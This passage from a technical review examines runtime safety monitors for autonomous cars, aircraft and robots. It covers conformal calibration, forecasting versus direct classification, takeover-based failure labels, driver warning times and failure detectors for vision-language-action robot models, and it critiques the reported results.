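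On ordinary racing-car images, adaptation lowered F1 from 99.56% to 97.13%. It also adds several passes through the evaluator and a weight update to every prediction. The method corrects for distorted images but not for forecasts that put the car in the wrong place.

### From a score to a probability interval

A classifier's raw output is often unreliable as a probability, so Mao and colleagues first correct it by comparing outputs with outcomes on held-out data. For example, if the car was safe in 80% of the cases where the output was about 0.9, the corrected probability of safety is 0.8.

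They then use conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. They sort held-out predictions by their corrected chance of safety and divide them into equal-sized bins. From each bin, they draw many random samples, and for each sample they measure the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that were actually safe. With 99 samples and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest gap. If that gap is 0.06 and the monitor predicts a chance of 0.82, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.88.

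The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. The bounds contained the measured error 96% to 99% of the time, against a target of 95%.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average, in this case over situations with similar predictions. Each bin's bound is fixed in advance, so a confident mistake in a new situation gets the same interval as a confident prediction in a familiar one, although Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen when the car meets something unfamiliar.

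### Results by horizon

Mao and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor marks as safe. Subtracting it from 100% gives the recall for unsafe cases. The table compares a monolithic image classifier with the composite design, which combines the codebook and the Transformer. The calibration error, measured after correction, is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes.

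| System and horizon in steps | F1, monolithic | F1, composite | Unsafe marked safe, monolithic | Unsafe marked safe, composite | Calibration error, monolithic | Calibration error, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.04% | 94.55% | 27.25% | 18.18% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Racing car, 120 | 79.51% | 89.35% | 39.48% | 27.01% | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Racing car, 180 | 73.83% | 79.03% | 54.11% | 35.72% | 0.009 | 0.000 |
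| Cart pole, 10 | 99.65% | 98.65% | 8.41% | 3.56% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Cart pole, 20 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 28.43% | 24.94% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Cart pole, 30 | 95.21% | 88.21% | 34.39% | 28.28% | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Donkey Car, 30 | 88.99% | 88.18% | 26.35% | 32.12% | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Donkey Car, 60 | 83.73% | 83.73% | 37.16% | 34.73% | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 77.18% | 77.18% | 42.83% | 41.92% | 0.075 | 0.146 |

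The 2023 study found that monolithic predictors did better and that composite ones deteriorated faster as the horizon grew. The 2025 study concludes the opposite, but its results clearly support this only for the racing car. Even there, the codebook seems to matter more than the forecasting, because without the codebook the composite Transformer had a lower F1 than the monolithic one at all three horizons.

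All four composite designs for the racing car missed fewer unsafe cases than any monolithic design at 120 and 180 steps. The three without a codebook may have done so only because they output "unsafe" more readily. A fair test would compare the designs at the same rate of false alarms.

F1 is a poor measure of how well the predictors did on cart pole. At 20 steps, one composite predictor had an F1 of 99.11% even though it marked 19.68% of unsafe cases as safe. Both figures can be correct only if at most about 8% of the test cases were unsafe. With so few unsafe cases, a predictor that always output "safe" would have an F1 of at least 95.6%, higher than that of any monolithic predictor.

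On the physical car, no composite design beat the monolithic classifier on F1. The two designs in the table have identical F1 scores at 60 and 90 steps, even though they miss different shares of unsafe cases. This would be an unlikely coincidence, so it may be a reporting error.

Correcting the scores usually made the probabilities much more accurate. For the monolithic classifier on the racing car at 180 steps, it cut the calibration error from 0.139 to 0.009. Mao and colleagues conclude that probabilities suit uncertain systems better than labels do. But a low calibration error doesn't by itself make a monitor useful. A monitor that always output the average safety rate would have an error near zero, yet it couldn't tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

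### Forecasting a safety metric

If engineers can measure the quantity that defines safety, a monitor can forecast that one number instead of a whole image. Sharifi and colleagues built such monitors for the taxiing aircraft described in the first section and for a simulated car with the same 5-metre limit. The aircraft monitor takes the past nine seconds of perception network outputs and distances from the centreline, along with conditions such as cloud cover, and forecasts the distance over the next three seconds.

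The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a time-series network that predicts all future steps at once, was the best of the four forecasters at this horizon. It outputs several quantiles for each step. The true value should exceed the 99.5% quantile only once in 200 forecasts, so a monitor that uses this quantile is very cautious. If the median forecast is 1 metre inside the limit but the 99.5% quantile is 0.2 metres beyond it, a monitor that uses the 99.5% quantile warns and one that uses the median does not.

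| Requirement | Precision, median | Recall, median | Precision, 99.5% quantile | Recall, 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of centreline | 99.3% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 80.4% | 61.8% | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| Car within 5 m of centreline | 88.0% | 62.7% | 60.5% | 98.5% |

The first row probably overstates the monitor's performance. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, so the monitor often only had to predict that an existing violation would continue. The test data also came from later parts of the same runs as the training data.

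Sharifi and colleagues also tested a 12-second horizon on the aircraft. At this horizon, DeepAR predicted violations more accurately than the other forecasters, even though it forecasts one step at a time and so should accumulate the most error. It was still less accurate than the Temporal Fusion Transformer at three seconds. DeepAR's computing time grew with the horizon, reaching 10 milliseconds or more with longer histories, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer took about 2 milliseconds throughout.

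### Adjusting the safety margin during operation

The conformal bounds described so far stay fixed after calibration. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the bound as new results arrive. The monitor forecasts a car's next five states from the last five. It then subtracts the required distance from the smallest forecast distance to an obstacle, and raises an alarm if the result is less than an error margin.

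Once the true distances are known, the monitor checks its earlier forecast and updates the error rate that sets the margin:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate currently in use, and $\gamma$ controls how fast $\delta_t$ adjusts. The value of $e_t$ is 1 if the forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each acceptable forecast raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005. The increases and decreases cancel out when one forecast in ten is an error.

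This guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but only as an average over time, so the errors could all occur just before a crash. After $T$ steps, the error rate is at most $\delta + (\delta+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, which is 20.5% after 200 steps and about 11% after 2,000.

A wider margin also causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. A program saves the driving histories that led to poor forecasts, groups similar ones and trains an extra forecaster for each group. The monitor then uses the forecaster whose training data best match the current situation. The original forecaster is still needed because the version retrained on corners became worse on straight sections.

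The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars. The first was a one-tenth-scale car that drove through hallways with faulty lidar (laser distance) readings. The second was a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and was tested with up to five. The table shows recall, with precision in brackets.

| Method | Five lidar rays missing | Noisy lidar | Five other vehicles |
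|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 48% (100%) | 79% (97%) | 82% (71%) |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% (85%) | 90% (79%) | 90% (67%) |
| Adaptive margin | 56% (92%) | 96% (61%) | 97% (54%) |
| Adaptive margin and extra forecasters | 94% (76%) | 98% (79%) | 98% (59%) |

When lidar rays were missing, the adaptive margin had no better recall than the fixed one. The extra forecasters improved recall, but they had trained on earlier examples of the same fault, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle a fault the first time it occurs. The monitor also received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, even when the car's lidar was faulty.

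### A warning for test pilots

Test pilots perform demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour engineers do not yet know. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that signals when the pilot should abort. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

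A linear formula forecasts the aircraft's motion 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three measurements. The monitor compares the forecast with examples from earlier simulations. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.

Feldman and colleagues set the threshold using 50 unsafe runs, which limits missed warnings rather than false alarms. For a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, because $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, which rounds up to 46. With 50 runs, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft resemble the simulated ones.

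In tests on 500 simulated flights, the monitor's miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. It recognised safe flights more reliably than a version that compared the raw measurements without forecasting. Forecasting the sideways acceleration and comparing it directly with the acceleration limit worked even better, but that requires a safety rule simple enough to check during flight. A 0.25-second warning is also very short for a human. The F-16 engineers treated 1.5 seconds as the point at which an automatic system should step in.

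### When forecasting is worth the cost

For robot arms, *WAtcher* (2026) measured what forecasting adds by training the same safety classifier with and without forecast images. On actions proposed by the robot's controller, forecasting raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, from 80.2% to 85.3%. Replacing the forecasts with the true future from a simulator gave 89.9%, so even perfect forecasts would have added less than 5 points. Forecasting added 29 milliseconds per action. In *ReAP* (2026), a forecasting monitor took 81 milliseconds, including the time to generate the robot's action, compared with 10 milliseconds for a detector that used only the current observation.

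These delays are short compared with a three-second horizon. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 metres in 81 milliseconds. The greater drawback is that engineers must train a second network, and the evaluator must work despite its errors. If they have plenty of labelled failures and need only one horizon and one safety rule, the Donkey Car results give them little reason to add the second network.

Forecasting is more useful when the monitor must compare actions before the robot takes them, as latent safety filters do. It also makes the safety rule easier to change. If the Donkey Car were allowed to use both lanes, engineers could keep the forecaster and retrain only the evaluator. Because forecasters are trained on unlabelled recordings, developers can use large amounts of ordinary driving data even when they have few labelled failures.

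The case for forecasting is weaker at long horizons, where Mao and colleagues expected its advantage to be greatest. In their tests, the composite design with the codebook still missed 36% of unsafe cases at 180 steps on the racing car and 42% at 90 steps on the physical car.

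## Learning from human takeovers, and warning the driver

Test drives on public roads produce few crashes because a safety driver usually takes over in time, but the takeovers can serve as labels instead. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW used takeovers to train a monitor on recordings from BMW's development vehicles. They designed it to warn the driver, so its value depends on how reliably a takeover indicates danger and on what a driver can do with a few seconds' notice.

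### Disengagements as labels

A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to human control. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes two kinds. An automatic disengagement happens when the car violates one of its own requirements, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a minimum confidence in the objects it detects. A manual disengagement happens when the safety driver takes over although the car would have kept driving. Kuhn counts both as failures but considers manual ones more critical, because the car did not detect the problem.

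The ten seconds before each disengagement count as an example of failure, and ten-second stretches of successful driving count as examples of safe driving. Nobody has to label the recordings by hand, and collecting them takes no extra people because the safety drivers have to be in the car anyway.

The monitor needs no access to the driving software. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the project at the university, says in TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* that the team ignores "what the car thinks" and looks for patterns in what happens. This makes the method easy to transfer to another car. However, the labels, like others taken from recorded runs, can go out of date when the driving software changes.

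### Vehicle state, camera images and planned paths

The first version, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), trained an LSTM only on sequences of vehicle-state data and the number of objects the car had detected. On three months of BMW recordings, the LSTM predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

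Vehicle state gives little early warning of some failures. A car approaching a crowded junction, for example, may still be driving smoothly. The team therefore added a camera model in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*. As Kuhn describes it, a program subtracts successive video frames to show what has moved, then combines several of these difference images into one. An image-recognition network then estimates the probability that the sequence will end in a disengagement.

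The camera model tends to recognise difficult surroundings, such as crowded intersections, several seconds before a failure, while the vehicle-state model tends to react to sudden braking or swerving immediately before it. The monitor averages their probabilities. If the camera model gives 0.8 and the state model gives 0.4, the average is 0.6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Averaging can prevent a warning when only one model detects a problem. Seven seconds before a failure, the camera model might give 0.9 and the state model 0.05, and the average of 0.475 would not trigger a warning.

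The third input was the car's planned path. A change of plan can take seconds to show up in the car's speed or steering, so planned paths may reveal trouble earlier. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* collected more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives and trained an LSTM on sequences of planned paths. The LSTM beat earlier methods that use similarly compact data by a little more than 3% in a ROC analysis. Kuhn later combined all three inputs.

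| Input | Information | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | Speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, turning rate | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | Successive paths of 30 points each | 79.6% |
| Camera images | Changes between video frames | 85.1% |
| All three | Average of the three probabilities | 89.1% |

### What the accuracy figures imply

On 14 hours of driving, the version that used camera and vehicle state data predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false positive rate of 20%. With all three inputs, the monitor predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%.

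These figures come from a dataset in which failures are far more common than in ordinary driving. TUM reports about 2,500 takeovers. The ten seconds before each of them add up to about seven hours, half of the 14 hours in the dataset. The other half would then be safe sequences, which suggests that the researchers used roughly equal numbers of each. The accuracy also suggests a high share of failures, because a monitor that wrongly flags 20% of safe sequences cannot be right more than 85% of the time unless over a quarter of all the sequences end in a disengagement.

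Suppose instead that a car needs one takeover per hour. The hour contains 360 ten-second stretches, and 359 of them are safe. If the monitor classifies each stretch once and wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones, it gives about 54 false warnings and at most one correct one.

The source of the safe sequences also matters. If most come from open roads and most failures happen at busy junctions, a monitor can score well just by recognising junctions. This may have happened in the EvoEye experiments.

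The headline figures also combine automatic and manual disengagements. Predicting an automatic disengagement partly means predicting when the car's own checks will trigger one, which gives earlier warning but doesn't reveal failures the car would have missed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites an analysis of disengagement reports in which humans initiated 25% of the sampled disengagements. With that mix, a monitor that predicted 95% of automatic disengagements and 59% of manual ones would predict 86% overall.

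### Measuring the gap to a human driver

Developers can also get failure labels from recordings in which a human drives throughout. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from camera images and recent driving data. They then marked a moment as a failure if the network's output differed too much from what the human did. If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed, and $\bar A_t$ and $\bar S_t$ are the network's, the moment is a failure if

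$$|A_t - \bar A_t| \ge T_a \quad \text{or} \quad |S_t - \bar S_t| \ge T_s.$$

The researchers tried three pairs of thresholds: 5° and 2 km/h, 7° and 3 km/h, and 10° and 5 km/h. Suppose the human drives at 48 km/h with the wheel at 3°, and the network outputs 50.5 km/h and 5°. The speeds differ by 2.5 km/h, so this is a failure under the first pair but not the other two. The monitor's label is "hazardous" if a failure occurs now or within the next two seconds.

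Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the monitor on another, and tested both on the third. The monitor needed separate data because a network makes unusually small errors on its own training examples.

The evaluation compared handing control to a human at moments chosen by the monitor with handing it over at regular intervals. With humans doing 25% of the driving, the reported gain in safety was 19% under the strictest definition and 154% under the loosest. These percentages make sense if they compare the failures that remain under each system. On that reading, the monitor's handovers removed about 37% of failures under the strictest definition and 70% under the loosest, compared with 25% for regular handovers. The monitor also did better than one based on the driving network's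 own uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the human takes over at once and drives without error.

This method labels every moment of an ordinary drive, without takeovers or a safety driver. Its weakness is that the network can differ from the human driver without being dangerous. The driving network did not receive the driver's route as input, so it could not predict whether the car would turn or go straight. Hecker and colleagues attribute many of its failures at intersections to this. If the human turns left where the network would have gone straight, the method labels the moment "hazardous" even if both choices were safe.

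The method can also miss danger because the network receives the human's recent speed and steering at every step, so its small errors don't accumulate as they would if it were driving. For example, if the network steers slightly too far to the right, the error stays within the threshold throughout the recording, but it could take a real car off the road.

Researchers have combined the two kinds of label. Kuhn describes earlier work in which Fridman and colleagues compared Tesla's Autopilot with their own steering network and used the disagreement to predict when Autopilot would disengage. Their system, which was meant only for highways, predicted this five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

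### Takeovers that are not failures

After a takeover, no one can observe what the car would have done next. A safety driver cannot let a crash happen to find out, as a simulator can in EvoEye. Kuhn uses disengagements as the closest available substitute for crashes, while acknowledging that not every disengagement would have led to one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator".

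Drivers often take over because they don't want to find out what the car will do. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described intervening before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the system. One said of a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Such a takeover may be sensible, since the car could crash if the driver trusted it wrongly. But takeovers used as training labels reflect the driver's confidence in the car as well as the danger. A monitor trained on nervous drivers would warn more often than one trained on relaxed drivers, even if the cars behaved identically.

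The safe class can contain errors too. If the car passes too close to a cyclist and the safety driver doesn't react, the recording counts as successful driving.

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the cause of each takeover automatically. They wanted to improve a driving policy, not train a monitor, but the labels raise the same problems. They analysed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and reconstructed typical cases in the CARLA simulator.

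The method looks for another road user whose behaviour was rare in the driving policy's training. A prediction network, trained on the policy's past experience, generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under the resulting distribution, the method marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It treats the period from the first unfamiliar moment to the takeover as the cause. In one case, the network predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. If no road user behaved unfamiliarly, the method classifies the takeover as casual, meaning that the policy had not failed.

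The researchers tested the method on 2,400 "casual" cases, which were frames from normal driving treated as if a driver had taken over. It classified 92.5% of them correctly, and 99.7% when limited to road users within 20 metres. This shows that the method rarely finds a cause in ordinary traffic, but not how well it separates needless takeovers from justified ones, which often happen in similar traffic.

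In another test, the researchers put rubbish on the road to represent obstacles that the car's perception had missed, and had a simulated driver stop for it. The method found no fault in the driving policy in 94.7% of 600 frames. That is the right label for retraining the policy, but a safety monitor needs the opposite label because the car was about to hit something.

Knowing when the mistake happened made retraining much more effective. Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy in simulations that varied the traffic from a chosen moment onwards. When they started from the moment their method had identified as the cause of the takeover, the policy passed 82% of tests with crossing pedestrians and cyclists and 81% of tests with a vehicle cutting in. When they started from a random moment, it passed 49% and 50%. Starting at the takeover itself brought almost no improvement, because the mistake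 had happened by then.

A fixed ten-second window does not account for this timing. If a cyclist suddenly speeds up two seconds before the takeover, the previous eight seconds are also labeled as a failure, although nothing unusual was happening. No monitor could predict the cyclist's decision from those eight seconds. A monitor whose output matches the label has probably learned that cyclists were nearby or that the junction is risky. Its warning can still be useful, but it indicates a risky place more than an approaching event.

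Takeover labels also become scarcer as cars improve. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km between disengagements for automated vehicles in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 122 million km to collect the 2,600 disengagements that the Munich team used.

### How much warning a driver needs

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Average takeover times in the literature range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was only 1.14 seconds, possibly because test drivers were already watching the road.

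Drivers respond more slowly in dense traffic. In one of the reviewed experiments, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a warning timed for the average would leave some of them too little time. Regaining full control also takes longer than making a first movement of the wheel. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which drivers who had not been paying attention took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

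The studies in the review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested a seven-second warning in a driving simulator. Each of 57 drivers performed a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, then had to steer around a collision ahead. They did this nine times, with varying traffic and task difficulty. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and a greater sense of risk. Harder memory tasks made drivers less satisfied with their performance and reduced their minimum time to collision, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered.

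Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Performance and satisfaction were best when five or six seconds remained after the driver had taken control. From the drivers' answers, the researchers derived a formula for the preferred warning time in seconds:

$$\text{preferred warning} = 6.14 + 0.86 \times \text{takeover time}.$$

For the review's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, this gives about 8.5 seconds. With a seven-second warning, a driver who takes the average time to take over has 4.3 seconds left to act. That was enough to avoid a crash in the simulator, but less than people found comfortable.

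The Munich monitor's seven seconds run from the warning to the safety driver's takeover, while the simulator's seven seconds run from the warning to the obstacle. If a safety driver took over two seconds before a collision would have happened, the monitor's warning came nine seconds before that collision. The extra time in each case is unknown because the takeover prevented anyone from seeing what would have happened without it.

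Some researchers therefore propose adjusting the warning to the situation. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) ran two simulator studies for *Your Interface, Your Control*. One, with 37 drivers, tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and the other, with 29 drivers, tested where to display them. They recommend an early warning on the windscreen for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and a later one on the centre console for hazards in simple surroundings.

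In the experiment with 57 drivers, a real obstacle followed every takeover request. A learned monitor can also give false warnings, and drivers who had already received dozens of them that day might react more slowly or not at all.

### Whether a reason or a suggestion helps

If a warning gives no reason, the driver has to search for the problem. Hecker and colleagues found it hard to tell from the images why their monitor had marked some scenes as hazardous, and suggested adding short messages such as "road getting too narrow". Kuhn suggests highlighting the parts of the camera image that most influenced the car's network. Some driving models can now generate explanations of their actions in words, though these may not match what caused the actions.

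A driver needs time to use such information. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when the car suggests an action, such as overtaking or avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and response. They used the answers and the accuracy of the car's suggestions to calculate which response had the highest expected gain, then compared that response with what drivers did in two simulator experiments with 54 people each.

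When the drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the calculated best. With less time, they defaulted to simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a possible collision, regardless of what the car suggested. A detailed message two seconds before a hazard is therefore unlikely to improve the decision.

There is less evidence about workload. Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved further from the best one. The alerts improved drivers' decisions but increased their mental effort, and only eight people took part.

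### Failures without a warning

A car that fails to detect a hazard cannot warn the driver about it. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied these silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. The drivers had to supervise a car as it drove itself through a town. Six times during the drive, the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a construction site, and others were hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

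The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 12. One group had no special display. Another saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, so a missing box could reveal an object the car had not detected. A third saw the car's planned path, which ran straight through an undetected hazard, and the fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

- **Trust** rose by 15.5 points with the planned path and by 20.8 points with both displays, compared with no display. Drivers' ratings ranged from 0 to 91.
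- **Situation awareness**, which drivers rated after each event, rose by 0.61 points with the boxes alone. The average rating was 5.2. Adding the path to the boxes lowered awareness by 0.45 points, which the researchers attribute to too much information on the windscreen.
- **Perceived safety** did not differ significantly between the groups.
- **Successful takeovers** did not differ significantly either ($p = 0.2$).

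Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue, from a further analysis, that the displays help indirectly. All three displays increased awareness, and drivers with greater awareness were more likely to take over, though the direct effect of each display was close to zero. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been more alert than someone who hasn't. The null result is also weak evidence, because the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays.

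The increase in trust could be harmful. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, even though they had watched it fail repeatedly, and they were not measurably better at stepping in.

The surroundings mattered much more than the display. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

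Drivers took over in about 85% of the 218 failures in the analysis. This overstates how many crashes they would have prevented, because the simulator counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10° or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, and then skipped the rest of the scene. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in that time, but it needs 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s².

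## Robot monitors trained on successful and failed runs

Unlike a safety driver, a robot researcher can usually let a bad attempt continue, because failure often does little harm, such as dropping a cup. Every run then ends in a known success or failure, which can serve as its safety label. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) used such labels to train a monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

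People can ask a VLA to do tasks it has never practised. Gu and colleagues put typical success rates at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones. Nobody can collect failed runs for every new task in advance, so they trained one monitor on several tasks and tested it on others. A run counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task, even if it only ran out of time. A run in which the robot knocks over a glass but still finishes would count as a success, so the label measures usefulness more directly than safety.

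### One label for a whole run

The monitor, also called SAFE, receives the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into an action. Gu and colleagues tried two small networks on these features. One is an LSTM, which outputs a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 at every step. Its training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \left[\, y_i \log s_{i,t} + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_{i,t}) \,\right],$$

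where $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded.

The label $y_i$ does not depend on the time step $t$, so every step of a failed run is labelled a failure, even the first. Training on many runs partly corrects for this. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, and all 100 look alike for the first few seconds. The network receives similar early features labelled 1 in 40 runs and 0 in 60, so the score that minimises the loss there is 0.4. If the robot later drops a pot, and this happens only in failed runs, the features that follow are always labelled 1, and the score rises towards 1. Gu and colleagues also weight the two classes to count equally, which would move the early score from 0.4 to 0.5.

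The other network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), looks at each step separately. It gives step $k$ a value $p_k$ between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} p_k, \qquad L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_{i,t}) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_{i,t} \Big].$$

The score is a running total, so if the first four values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. The loss pushes the score at step $t$ towards its maximum, $t$, in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. Because every later total includes the first step's value, the start of a run has the most weight in training, although it usually contains the least evidence of failure.

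Both networks have only one or two layers, which limits how closely they can fit the training tasks. They usually train in less than a minute and add less than a millisecond to each of the VLA's decisions.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Gu and colleagues use a version of conformal prediction that sets a separate threshold for each step. A fixed threshold would work poorly for the MLP because its score can only rise, so a long successful run may end with a higher score than a failed run has after a few seconds.

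In a simplified version, engineers first average the scores of some successful runs at each step, which might give 0.2 at step 10 and 0.5 at step 100. They then take 99 other successful runs and record the most that each run's score rises above the average curve. To allow false alarms in 10% of successful runs, they choose the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers, say 0.15, and add it to the whole curve. The threshold is then 0.35 at step 10 and 0.65 at step 100, so a score of 0.5 triggers a warning at step 10 but not at step 100. SAFE also varies the added amount from step to step.

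Calibration uses only the worst excess from each run, so the guarantee covers the run as a whole. A new successful run has at most a 10% chance of ever crossing the threshold. As with other thresholds calibrated on successful runs, the guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

The calibration runs came from tasks that the monitor had trained on, so the guarantee may not hold on other tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of the five test settings and exceeded it in the other three. The simpler detectors that Gu and colleagues tested had the same problem.

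### Results on new tasks

The simulated tests used three VLAs, OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long household tasks, three of which the researchers kept out of training. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups, each with four tasks, and the researchers kept out one task from each. The strongest simple alternative on average was a nearest-neighbour method, which stores features from past runs and checks whether the current ones are closer to those of failures or successes. The table gives the ROC-AUC on new tasks.

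| VLA and benchmark | Nearest neighbours | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| $\pi_0$, SimplerEnv | 0.713 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.780 | 0.770 |

On familiar tasks, the averages were much closer: 0.813 for nearest neighbours, 0.814 for the MLP and 0.823 for the LSTM. The MLP's advantage on new tasks comes mostly from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO-10 rows, it averages 0.757, against 0.748 for nearest neighbours. SimplerEnv has only one new task per robot, and its results varied a lot with the choice of task. The experiments support the claim that a VLA's features contain signs of failure that carry over between tasks, but they give weaker evidence that a trained network detects those signs better than a simple nearest-neighbour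 comparison.

In LIBERO-10, the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last the full time. A failure detector that only counted steps would therefore score perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of that task's shortest run.

The real-robot test used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with three tasks kept out of training. The MLP's ROC-AUC was 0.868 on familiar tasks but only 0.642 on new ones, compared with 0.603 for the best nearest-neighbour version. In simulation, many of $\pi_0$-FAST's failures looked alike to the monitor because the arm drifted into strange positions whatever the task. The real failures were more varied, and the researchers suggest this is why no detector did well on them.

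In one LIBERO-10 test, the MLP predicted 40% of $\pi_0$-FAST's failures after a single step, before the robot had time to make a mistake, so it must have been reacting to the task or the starting scene. Such a warning could prevent a wasted attempt, but it is closer to an estimate of difficulty than to error detection.

### Detectors that need no failed runs

SAFE's real-robot test used 780 runs, half of them failures, but even a large collection may not include the kind of failure that happens next. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports many different failures in the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed at various angles, or never left the table. The paper's method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful examples and treats anything unfamiliar as a possible failure.

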